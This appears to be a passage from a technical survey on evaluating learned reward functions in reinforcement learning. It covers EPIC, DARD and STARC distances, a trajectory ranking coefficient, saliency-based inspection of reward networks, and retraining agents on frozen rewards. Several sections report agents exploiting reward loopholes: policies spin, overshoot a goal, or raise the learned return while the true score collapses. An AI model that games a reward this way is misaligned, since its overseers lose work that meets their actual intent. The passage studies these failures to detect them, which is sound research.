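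The coverage condition is also partly circular. To know K, the examiner must know which transitions the policy optimised for the learned reward visits, and finding that out means training the policy, which she hoped to avoid. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

A large distance between two reward functions does not guarantee high regret. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy has the same expected return, so the regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

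### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues give an example of a difference that EPIC detects but rollouts miss. It uses two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which goes through the middle row. But Cliff deducts 4 points for falling off that route. If the grid is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row instead, which incurs a 1-point penalty but stays clear of the drop. The detour is better roughly when an agent in the middle row would fall more than once in four attempts.

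The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. A designer who trained a policy on each reward in a grid without slipping would see identical behaviour and could conclude that the rewards are equivalent. The distance shows that they differ, but not that the difference affects behaviour only when the agent can slip. If the agent will only ever work where it can't slip, the 0.27 reflects a difference that won't affect its behaviour.

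### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well trained policies do. They used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They knew the true reward and used it to generate the data for four learned rewards. One came from regression, which fits a network directly to true reward values, and one from preferences between short trajectories. The other two came from an adversarial method, which trains a reward and an agent against each other until the agent behaves like an expert demonstrator.

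They measured each reward's distance from the true one under three kinds of coverage: a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 5 percent at each step. Then they trained nine new policies on each reward in the original maze, and nine more in a maze with the wall moved far enough that policies from the original maze ran straight into it. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

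| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
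| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separate the two usable rewards from the two useless ones in both mazes and under all three kinds of coverage, even though Gleave and colleagues computed them using only transitions from the original maze. The adversarial rewards failed even though the agents trained alongside them had done about as well as an expert.

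Among the good rewards, the distance predicts little about how well the trained policies perform. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the preference reward is, but policies trained on the preference reward did better in the changed maze. They also did better there than policies trained on the true reward, by more than the margin of error. Since no reward can be more correct than the true one, this second difference must come from the optimiser. Ranking the five rewards by rollouts in the changed maze would put the true reward third.

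Four learned rewards in two clusters are not many data points. Gleave and colleagues also measured versions of the rewards saved during learning. Distance and regret fell nearly in step as learning progressed, which gives the result some further support.

They also tested deliberately bad coverage, in one case by confining a random policy to a square 0.09 units wide that excluded the goal, 0.5 units away. The regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, while the worst of the adversarial rewards scored 0.558 and so looked better. The meaning of an EPIC distance therefore depends on its coverage, and a designer can't take a cut-off such as 0.1 from one experiment and use it in another.

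### What the comparison costs

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five hand-written rewards in PointMass, a simpler task in which the agent speeds up or slows down along a line.

| Method | Time in seconds | Random seeds | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick EPIC | 17 | 3 | 0.023 |
| Full EPIC | 6,738 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Policy training | 14,745 (estimated) | 3 | not given |

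Quick EPIC is more than 800 times faster than policy training, and its interval of 0.023 is narrow enough to distinguish a good reward from a bad one in PointMaze. Full EPIC takes almost half as long as training, mostly to gain precision that few designers would need.

The training time is extrapolated from a single policy, which Gleave and colleagues trained in 16 minutes and 23 seconds. The total equals 15 such runs, three for each of the five rewards. The task is among the easiest control tasks. Training a humanoid robot takes far longer, which would increase EPIC's time advantage.

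EPIC needs more reward evaluations than training does, because it pairs every sampled transition with thousands of random states and actions. The quick version evaluated the rewards 16.7 million times and the full version 1.07 billion times, while fifteen training runs of a million steps each need about 15 million evaluations. This hardly matters for hand-written formulas. But if the reward were a large network that took a millisecond per evaluation, the evaluations alone would take more than four and a half hours for quick EPIC and more than twelve days for full EPIC. Smaller samples would reduce this time but make the results less precise. EPIC's saving in environment steps is much more certain, since the quick version took only 8,192 steps, compared with 15 million for the training runs.

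The table also omits the effort of obtaining a reference reward. The experimenters wrote the PointMass rewards themselves as formulas, so they already had a true reward. Expert coverage would also take extra effort, because somebody has to train the expert.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed one more reward for PointMaze, called Mirage, to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, the mirage, where it is higher than at the true goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall.

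A random policy seldom gets that far, and an expert heading for the goal would not normally pass by. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 under random coverage and 0.00005 under expert coverage. Both distances are lower than the regression reward's, so an examiner using either kind of coverage would have picked Mirage as the best candidate. Policies trained on Mirage ended with a true return of −30.4, about as bad as with the worst adversarial reward, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

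This is consistent with the regret bound. The best policy for Mirage spends its time in a place that expert coverage barely includes, so K is enormous and the bound allows almost any loss.

Under mixed coverage the distance rose to 0.397. The expert half of the mixture took the agent around the wall, and the random half made it stray from the path to the goal, so it sometimes came across the mirage. This is a good argument for mixing policies, but it worked here because the mirage was close to the expert's route. Gleave and colleagues also knew where the error was. An examiner who didn't know this couldn't tell whether her mixture had reached the error.

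Ordinary training exposed the fault without depending on a lucky choice of transitions, because optimisation pushes the policy towards states where the learned reward is too high. A direct comparison could also find these states if the examiner added the trained policy's transitions to those it uses, but it would then require training a policy.

The random-coverage result included one warning sign, a 95 percent confidence interval that was very wide relative to the estimate. It ran from about 0.003 to 0.035, whereas the interval for the regression reward ran only from 0.0355 to 0.0361. When an estimate depends this heavily on which transitions were sampled, it suggests that a few rare ones account for most of the difference. Under expert coverage the estimate was also uncertain relative to its size, but the whole interval lay below 0.0001, so few examiners would have investigated it further.

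### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical formula draws destination states at random, whether or not the agent could reach them, so it needs the reward for moving from any state to any other in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward function may return a sensible value for this, but a learned network has never been trained on such a transition, so its output can be arbitrary. These arbitrary values then enter the average that EPIC computes for every transition.

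Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to predict where each action leads:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m_T(s')-m_T(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

Here m_T(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action A is random and the model predicts the next state. S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, but nearly all the transitions can now occur. The exception is the last term, which pairs S′ with S″. The agent might not be able to reach S″ from S′, though the two will usually be close together.

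Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, which simulates an arm. They included a hand-made reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use random coverage, and higher returns are better.

| Reward | Bouncing Balls: EPIC | Bouncing Balls: DARD | Bouncing Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
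|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, a regression reward that trains excellent policies is almost as far from the true reward by EPIC distance as an unrelated reward would be. In Reacher, the preference reward is closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than the regression reward is, although it trains much worse policies. The order is correct in both tasks by DARD distance, but the size of that distance is a poor measure of how much worse the policies are. In Reacher, it rises only from 0.050 for the regression reward to 0.064 for the preference reward, while the return falls by 60 percent.

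EPIC worked on learned networks in PointMaze, so impossible transitions do not always spoil its results, but an examiner can't tell in advance whether they will. To test their explanation, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression reward on scrambled transitions of the kind EPIC uses. This reduced the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014.

DARD depends on its model of the environment. When Wulfe and colleagues tried models learned from data, most of the distances barely changed, but in Reacher under expert coverage the learned model made every learned reward look better than it should have. DARD also assumes that the environment will work the same way at deployment, so unlike EPIC, it can't detect problems that would appear only if, for example, a grid later became slippery. It does badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot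 takes tiny steps and is rewarded by its distance to a goal, because noise in the network can hide the small differences that DARD relies on.

### STARC and the lower bound

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes two theoretical criticisms of EPIC. First, EPIC's regret bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, ‖R_A‖₂, when it should measure it relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. If that difference is 1 point, losing 1 point is the worst possible result, however large the numbers in the reward function are. Second, EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

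Their own family of distances, STARC, starts with a different canonical form. The version they use most is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where S′ is the state that action a leads to and V^π(s) is the return a fixed policy π can expect from s under R. The policy can be any policy at all, such as one that acts at random, so nobody has to optimise one. The value terms remove shaping. Averaging over S′ removes differences that cancel out across an action's possible results, as with the earlier pair of rewards that gave 4 and 4, or 8 and 0, for two equally likely states. EPIC treats those two rewards as different. STARC treats them as equal, which is right for as long as the probabilities stay the same.

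After scaling both canonical rewards to the same size, STARC measures the distance between them. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound for any two policies π₁ and π₂ of which the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high:

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\left(\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-\min_{\pi}J(\pi)\right)d$$

J is the true expected return, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. This inequality also covers partly trained policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' original bound covers only optimal ones, which real training seldom reaches. If training starts from a decent policy and raises its return under the learned reward, the inequality limits how much true return the policy can lose.

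A matching lower bound implies that whenever d is large, the loss is also large for some pair of policies. Training may not end up at that pair, so a large d proves that a bad switch is possible but not that it will happen.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, which rose to 0.873 with a different way of measuring size and distance. DARD's advantage over EPIC nearly disappeared, probably because these rewards were exact tables, with no untrained regions to distort EPIC's results. How size and distance are measured can matter more than the choice of canonical form. With one combination of measures, the correlation for EPIC's canonical reward fell to 0.052.

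In larger environments STARC has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale that ends at 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These rewards are ranked correctly, but if a perfect reward can score 0.90, the upper bound can't be used to certify a reward in practice. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to the sum of absolute differences, in which noise accumulates instead of cancelling.

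Neither DARD nor STARC solves the problem that Mirage poses. An exact calculation over every state would include the mirage, but an estimate from samples includes it only if the samples contain it.

### When there is no true reward to compare with

All these distances need a reference reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues partly address this with the triangle inequality. If someone builds a careful stand-in and shows that it lies within 0.05 of the true reward, then a learned reward at a distance of 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true one. Later users can compare against the stand-in without consulting the true reward again, but someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound.

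Human labels can serve as a reference if the task is simple enough. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, as the reward for a simulated humanoid robot. The caption could be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No true reward exists for kneeling, so they had a person label whether each image of the robot showed the goal, then computed the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and these labels. They report that this distance correlated well with the performance of the trained policies.

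This works for poses because one image is enough to judge success. It would not work for driving, because an image of a car in its lane may come from a safe trip or a reckless one. Rocamonde and colleagues also had only one person, a co-author, judge their policies, and they warn that their procedure was basic and might be biased.

A further limit showed up in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill. CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but rose and fell erratically on the way there, and attempts to train an agent on it failed. When the scene had realistic textures and irrelevant parts of CLIP's output were filtered out, the reward followed the slope of the hill and training succeeded. EPIC ignores potential shaping by design, but shaping can determine whether an optimiser finds the best policy. In Bouncing Balls, too, policies trained on a shaped copy of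 the true reward scored 12.0, compared with 9.61 for policies trained on the true reward itself, although the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero. A distance can therefore show that a reward has the right goal, but not whether an agent can learn from it.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

Another reply is to use people's rankings of trajectories as the reference, as Knox and colleagues do in their sanity check for driving rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the examiner computes the return of each trajectory under the reward function, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

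$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

If the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

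The coefficient depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. Suppose one trajectory earns 6 points immediately and another earns 10 points three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 7.3, so the second trajectory ranks higher. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 5.1, so the first ranks higher. A designer can therefore discover that the problem is her discount factor rather than her reward function.

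Shaping can change the returns of trajectories that start in different states by different amounts, because it lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. Gleave and colleagues tested a distance based on the correlation of whole returns. In PointMass, where starting positions vary, this distance was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards. These uneven changes can also reverse the order of two trajectories and lower the coefficient of a sound reward. Comparing only trajectories that start in the same state avoids this, as long as the potential is zero wherever they end.

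A more serious difficulty is that people may judge an unfinished trajectory by its prospects, as in Van Roy's example of the robot and the treasure. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs. In five, only one robot reaches the treasure, and in the rest neither does, but the person prefers the one that gets closer. The true reward agrees with the person on the first five pairs and gives ties on the others, so its coefficient is 5/√(10 × 5) ≈ 0.71. A reward function that gives points for every step spent near the treasure can score 1, although an agent might collect those points by staying nearby without reaching it. Using only complete trajectories reduces the problem, but each judgement then takes more viewing time.

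Estimating the coefficient accurately also requires enough pairs. If a reward agrees with a person on 70 percent of all possible pairs and there are no ties, its true coefficient is 0.4. An estimate from 10 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.29, so this reward would be hard to distinguish from one that agrees on 80 percent and has a coefficient of 0.6. With 400 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.05.

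*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports the same problem in practice. The project used the coefficient to filter candidate rewards for a racing game before training agents on them. In a test with 400 preferences, the coefficient needed a dataset of a certain size before it could predict which trained agents would be preferred. The project's main experiments gathered only 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little. The paper still describes the coefficient as a way to screen rewards with very little compute when enough preferences are available, but notes that nobody has proved that a reward with a high coefficient will produce an agent people prefer.

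More preferences would not have revealed the flaw in Mirage if they all compared the wrong trajectories. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between Mirage and the true reward by correlating whole-episode returns, and on expert runs it was less than 0.00001. A person who ranked those runs perfectly would have put practically every pair in the same order as Mirage's returns.

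## Experiments that look inside a reward network

An examiner who has no reference reward for computing a distance, and no people to judge trajectories, can still study how a reward network arrives at its output. Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2020 and believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They fitted each network directly to true reward values, on transitions recorded from an expert policy. This was an easy case because no human error could enter the data, but some of the networks still learned the wrong rule.

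### Saliency maps, blurring and hand-made inputs

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward changes when one input changes slightly. The examiner computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input and draws the sizes of these derivatives as a map. If the reward were 3x + 0.1y, the derivatives would be 3 and 0.1, so x would be bright on the map and y dim. In a neural network, the derivatives vary with the input values, so each map describes only small changes around the values being examined.

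A single pixel seldom matters in a large image, because a ball or a ship covers many pixels, so occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position and, if the input is a stack of consecutive frames, about its motion. Blurring an 84 by 84 pixel image at every fifth position takes 17 × 17 = 289 evaluations of the reward, which is far less computation than training a policy.

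Counterfactual inputs are transitions that the examiner makes by hand, including ones that might never occur in the environment. She predicts the output the network should give if her hypothesis about its rule is right, then feeds in the transition and compares the actual output with her prediction.

A saliency map shows which inputs affect the output but not what the network computes from them, so any guess based on a map still needs to be tested with hand-made inputs. Michaud and colleagues also tried four saliency methods that were more elaborate, but these performed poorly on their rewards.

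### A reward for hiding the goal

The first environment was a gridworld, shown as an 11-by-11 greyscale image, in which an agent moves towards a goal block. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward depends on the images before and after each move, s and s′. It is 1 if the agent in s′ covers the spot where the goal was in s, and 0 otherwise.

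A network that followed this rule would have to use s to locate the goal. But the gradients were far larger for pixels in s′ than for pixels in s. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if none is. The second rule fits the training data perfectly because a goal in this gridworld disappears only when the agent covers it by standing on it.

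They then made three transitions by hand on which the two rules disagree.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | 0 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The first two outputs match the conjectured rule. The third suggests that the output keeps falling as more goals become visible, which the rule does not account for.

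Next, Michaud and colleagues changed the environment so that it always had a goal in both corners. The network now output about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly less than 0 instead of 0 elsewhere. Yet policies trained on these values earned almost exactly the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because standing on one goal leaves one visible instead of two, which raises the output from slightly below 0 to about 0, so reaching a goal was still the best thing the agent could do.

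The same flaw could make an agent fail in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal block once the agent reaches it. The learned reward would then be about 1 with no goal reached, so the agent would head for the object and earn a true return of 0. They did not build this environment, and an unfamiliar object in the image might change the network's output in some other way. But their first hand-made transition supports the prediction, since the network returned about 1 for a grid without goals.

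Whether the inspection raised a false alarm therefore depends on where the agent will work. Rollouts would have exposed the flaw only in the third environment, but a designer has little reason to build an environment with an object that removes goals until she knows that the network rewards the absence of goals.

### Two Atari games

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks for two Atari games and blurred parts of the input images to see which affected the output most. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it was the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it was the score display, which updates in the same frame in which the player earns the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. The score display in Breakout updates one step too late for the network to use it this way.

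When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. An examiner would probably have trusted the Breakout reward and rejected the Seaquest one. They then trained policies for 10 million steps, with and without the display, and measured the policies' true return.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
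|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the learned reward, removing the display lowered the return by 37 percent in Breakout but by 24 percent in Seaquest, even though the Seaquest reward was the one that had looked fragile. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, although the display has no effect on that reward. Those policies may have been using the display, or part of the difference may be chance, since the figures come without margins of error. In either case, the Seaquest reward remained usable without its most important input, so it would have been a mistake to reject it as useless.

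The Breakout result shows that a learned reward can pass these checks and still be a worse training signal than the true reward. The map looked sensible and the output held up after the change, but the policy trained on the learned reward earned only 39 percent of the return that the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward.

Michaud and colleagues attribute the false alarms to methods that treat every change in the output as equally important, whether or not it affects the best policy. They suggest that a measure such as EPIC could be a starting point for better methods. They also warn that their own methods could create "a false sense of security", because the methods are not guaranteed to uncover problems.

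### Maps without tests

The hand-made inputs were essential to the gridworld result, and studies that use saliency maps often leave out this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed how researchers had used the maps to explain the behaviour of trained agents (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019). They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

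In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, Atrey and colleagues found that the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. They altered the display in several ways, such as freezing it or replacing the score with random numbers. The agent's return fell by different amounts, but the display's brightness hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes was at most 0.27, so the map gave almost no indication of how much a false score would hurt the agent.

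Atrey and colleagues also point out that the game could never produce a blurred image, so a network's response to one may be arbitrary. Impossible transitions cause the same problem for EPIC. Atrey and colleagues studied policies, but both criticisms also apply to maps of reward networks. The way researchers use these maps has not changed much since. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that they typically make the maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

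### Explaining failures in robot tasks

Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency on rewards learned from comparisons. In Reacher, where the simulated arm spun instead of touching its target, the reward's gradient with respect to joint speed was only slightly positive. In the training data, higher speeds had occurred with slightly higher rewards. The small gradient mattered because the spinning arm reached speeds far outside the usual range. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of speed and by 2 for each unit of progress towards the target. Speeding up by 50 units then adds 5 to the reward, while moving 0.2 units closer to the target adds only 0.4. Tien and colleagues therefore drew a second map showing how much each input varied during a run.

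In another task, a robot arm had to bring food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In most of the training runs, the arm approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. The learned reward therefore keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The saliency map showed this fault because the gradient stayed nearly constant, when it should have changed sign once the arm went behind the head. The trained robot succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the true reward.

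These explanations are convincing, but they came after the failures. Tien and colleagues computed each map on a rollout of the policy trained on the faulty reward, so inspection did not remove the need to train a policy. An examiner could have found the feeding fault earlier by comparing two hand-made inputs, one with the spoon at the mouth and one with the spoon behind the head, but only if she had thought of the second. The fault in Reacher would have been harder to anticipate, because a slight gradient for speed looks harmless on ordinary runs, and the high speeds that made it harmful appeared only after training.

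Inspecting a reward on the kind of data it learned from can make a worse reward look better. When Tien and colleagues enlarged the reward network in one test, its EPIC distance from the true reward fell from 0.233 to 0.210 on that kind of data, but rose from 0.598 to 0.707 on the states agents visited during policy training.

### Are objectives simpler than policies?

Michaud and colleagues expect inspection to become more valuable as agents improve, because policies will become harder to read while objectives stay about as complicated as they are now. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

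The argument compares interpreting a reward with interpreting a policy's inner workings. The rollout method doesn't require interpreting the policy, because people can see that its behaviour went wrong without understanding how it chose its actions. The argument therefore counts against rollouts only where people can't judge the behaviour by watching it. Such cases may become more common as agents become more capable, but that is a further assumption.

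In Reacher, for example, the true reward is simpler than a good policy. The reward is minus the distance from the fingertip to the target, minus the squared size of the action, a formula that fits on one line. A good policy has to turn joint angles and speeds into the right torques at every moment.

Examining a learned reward function directly means reading a network rather than a one-line formula. In the experiments of Tien and colleagues, the reward network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the policy network had two of 100. For Reacher, that gives roughly 10,000 parameters for the reward and 12,000 for the policy. Reward models for language are often language models themselves and can be as large as the policies they train.

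A large reward network is not necessarily hard to examine, because it can compute a simple rule. The gridworld network computed a rule simpler than the true one, and the Seaquest network relied on a shortcut, a change in the digits. If training tends to produce such shortcuts, many faults will be simple enough to find. The argument about human objectives does not imply that faults will be simple, because it concerns only what people want. The examiner is looking for the places where the network departs from what people want, and those can be as irregular as the data and the training made them. A more capable agent will also reach situations that no human data covered, which gives the examiner more places to check even if the objective stays the same.

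A learned reward may also contain potential shaping, which makes it harder to read without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, partly solve this problem by removing the shaping before anyone looks at the reward. They search for the potential Φ that makes the reward as close to zero as possible on average:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left|\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\,\right|$$

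A second version minimises the change in reward from one step to the next. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, it recovered something close to the original reward, which was 1 for a single goal square, after random shaping had disguised it. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons remained noisy after the same treatment, though the goal usually stood out a little better. Rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true one. This suggests that the remaining irregularities are errors and not shaping, but an examiner who can't read the cleaned reward still doesn't know which behaviour those errors will produce.

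### Explaining a reward by comparing two runs

Control researchers have done little to follow up this work. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to evaluate a reward: the performance of trained policies, distances between rewards, and translation into a form that people can interpret. Its only example of the third is Jenner and Gleave's method. More of the recent work concerns language. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model. But *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey that covers such models, calls their interpretability an open challenge.

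Choosing what to show people is difficult. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) suggests listing a reward's features and weights when the features are few and understandable, and demonstrating actions when the reward is hard to interpret.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, developed a method that uses demonstrations. The examiner sees part of a run, an alternative that starts in the same state, and the average reward of each. If a car that drives straight gets 4 points and one that swerves towards the next lane gets 2, she can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. An algorithm searches for informative pairs using six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity between the two runs, and whether a policy trained on the reward might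 follow the alternative.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on one learned reward, in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A small neural network, standing in for the human examiner, learned from 800 pairs of runs, described by 46 hand-picked features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36 percent of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples, or that the features left out something important. They also describe the reward as noisy, with different values for situations that look much the same, which is further evidence against the assumption that learned rewards are simple.

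The best search algorithm took about 15 seconds per pair, or a little over four hours for 1,000 pairs. It also requires a policy already trained on the reward, to supply the original runs and to choose plausible alternatives. In this experiment, the adversarial method that learned the reward also trained a policy, so no extra training was needed. For a reward learned from comparisons of existing recordings, the examiner would have to train a policy first, which removes much of the advantage over rollouts.

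Someone who can predict a reward may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Wehner and colleagues did not test whether people could use their explanations to find faults in a reward, and they name a study with human users as the next step. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which participants teach a real robot arm by demonstration. The study compares demonstrations that people give after watching the robot's rollouts with those they give after an explanation of which features its reward leaves underspecified. The experimenters then learn a new reward from each set of demonstrations and compute the true reward of the trajectories that the new reward selects. This is a more practical measure because it shows how much each check helps people repair a reward.

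*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining language reward models, proposes a different experiment, which would test whether inspection can predict what a policy will do. The experimenter deliberately leaves one aspect of quality out when building a reward model, then uses the library to predict, before any reinforcement learning, which aspect the model neglects. The experimenter then trains a policy on the model and checks whether that aspect is the one that gets worse. *reward-lens* also leaves open whether a repair made by inspection would carry over to training. A reward model edited so that it no longer favours long answers in a direct test might still favour them once a policy optimises against it.

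## Experiments that retrain an agent on a frozen reward

Policies trained on the same learned reward can behave differently. In several experiments since 2018, experimenters judged a reward differently depending on whether they watched the agent that had helped to produce it or a new agent. Their judgment can also depend on how capable the agent is.

### Samplers and relearners

Training an agent while people compare clips of its behavior produces both a policy and a learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this agent the sampler, because its runs supply the clips. A relearner is a new agent that starts with random parameters and trains on the finished, frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues note that most earlier work looked only at the sampler.

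A sampler can behave well on a reward that is wrong in much of the environment. Suppose a simulated robot discovers early in training that spinning on the spot gets a high learned reward. People mark the spinning as bad, the updated reward gives it a low score, and the robot moves on to walking. Nearly all new clips then show walking, so the network learns to tell a good walk from a slightly better one. Few comparisons constrain its scores for crawling or falling over. This does not affect the sampler, which no longer does either, but a relearner begins by falling over, so its early training depends on those poorly constrained scores.

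The difference can be large, as it was for the two adversarial rewards in Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze experiment. Policies trained on the true reward earned −5.19 in this task.

| Reward | Return of the agent trained alongside it | Return of new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 |

The second reward looks slightly better than the true one when judged by its own agent. An examiner would have rejected it without any retraining because of its large EPIC distance from the true reward, but could measure that distance only because the true reward was available.

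In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison on nine Atari games. Their samplers learned from human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program stood in for the human and chose the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers then froze the reward from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than the samplers in any game, even though a fixed reward ought to be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned return kept rising during training while the game score collapsed.

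Ibarz and colleagues also examined the rewards directly, by plotting learned against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from simulated comparisons looked well aligned with the game score. But the stretches came from an agent that had already trained successfully, so they did not include the loopholes that a new agent would find. Inspecting the reward on that agent's data made the reward look sound when it was not, as watching the agent had.

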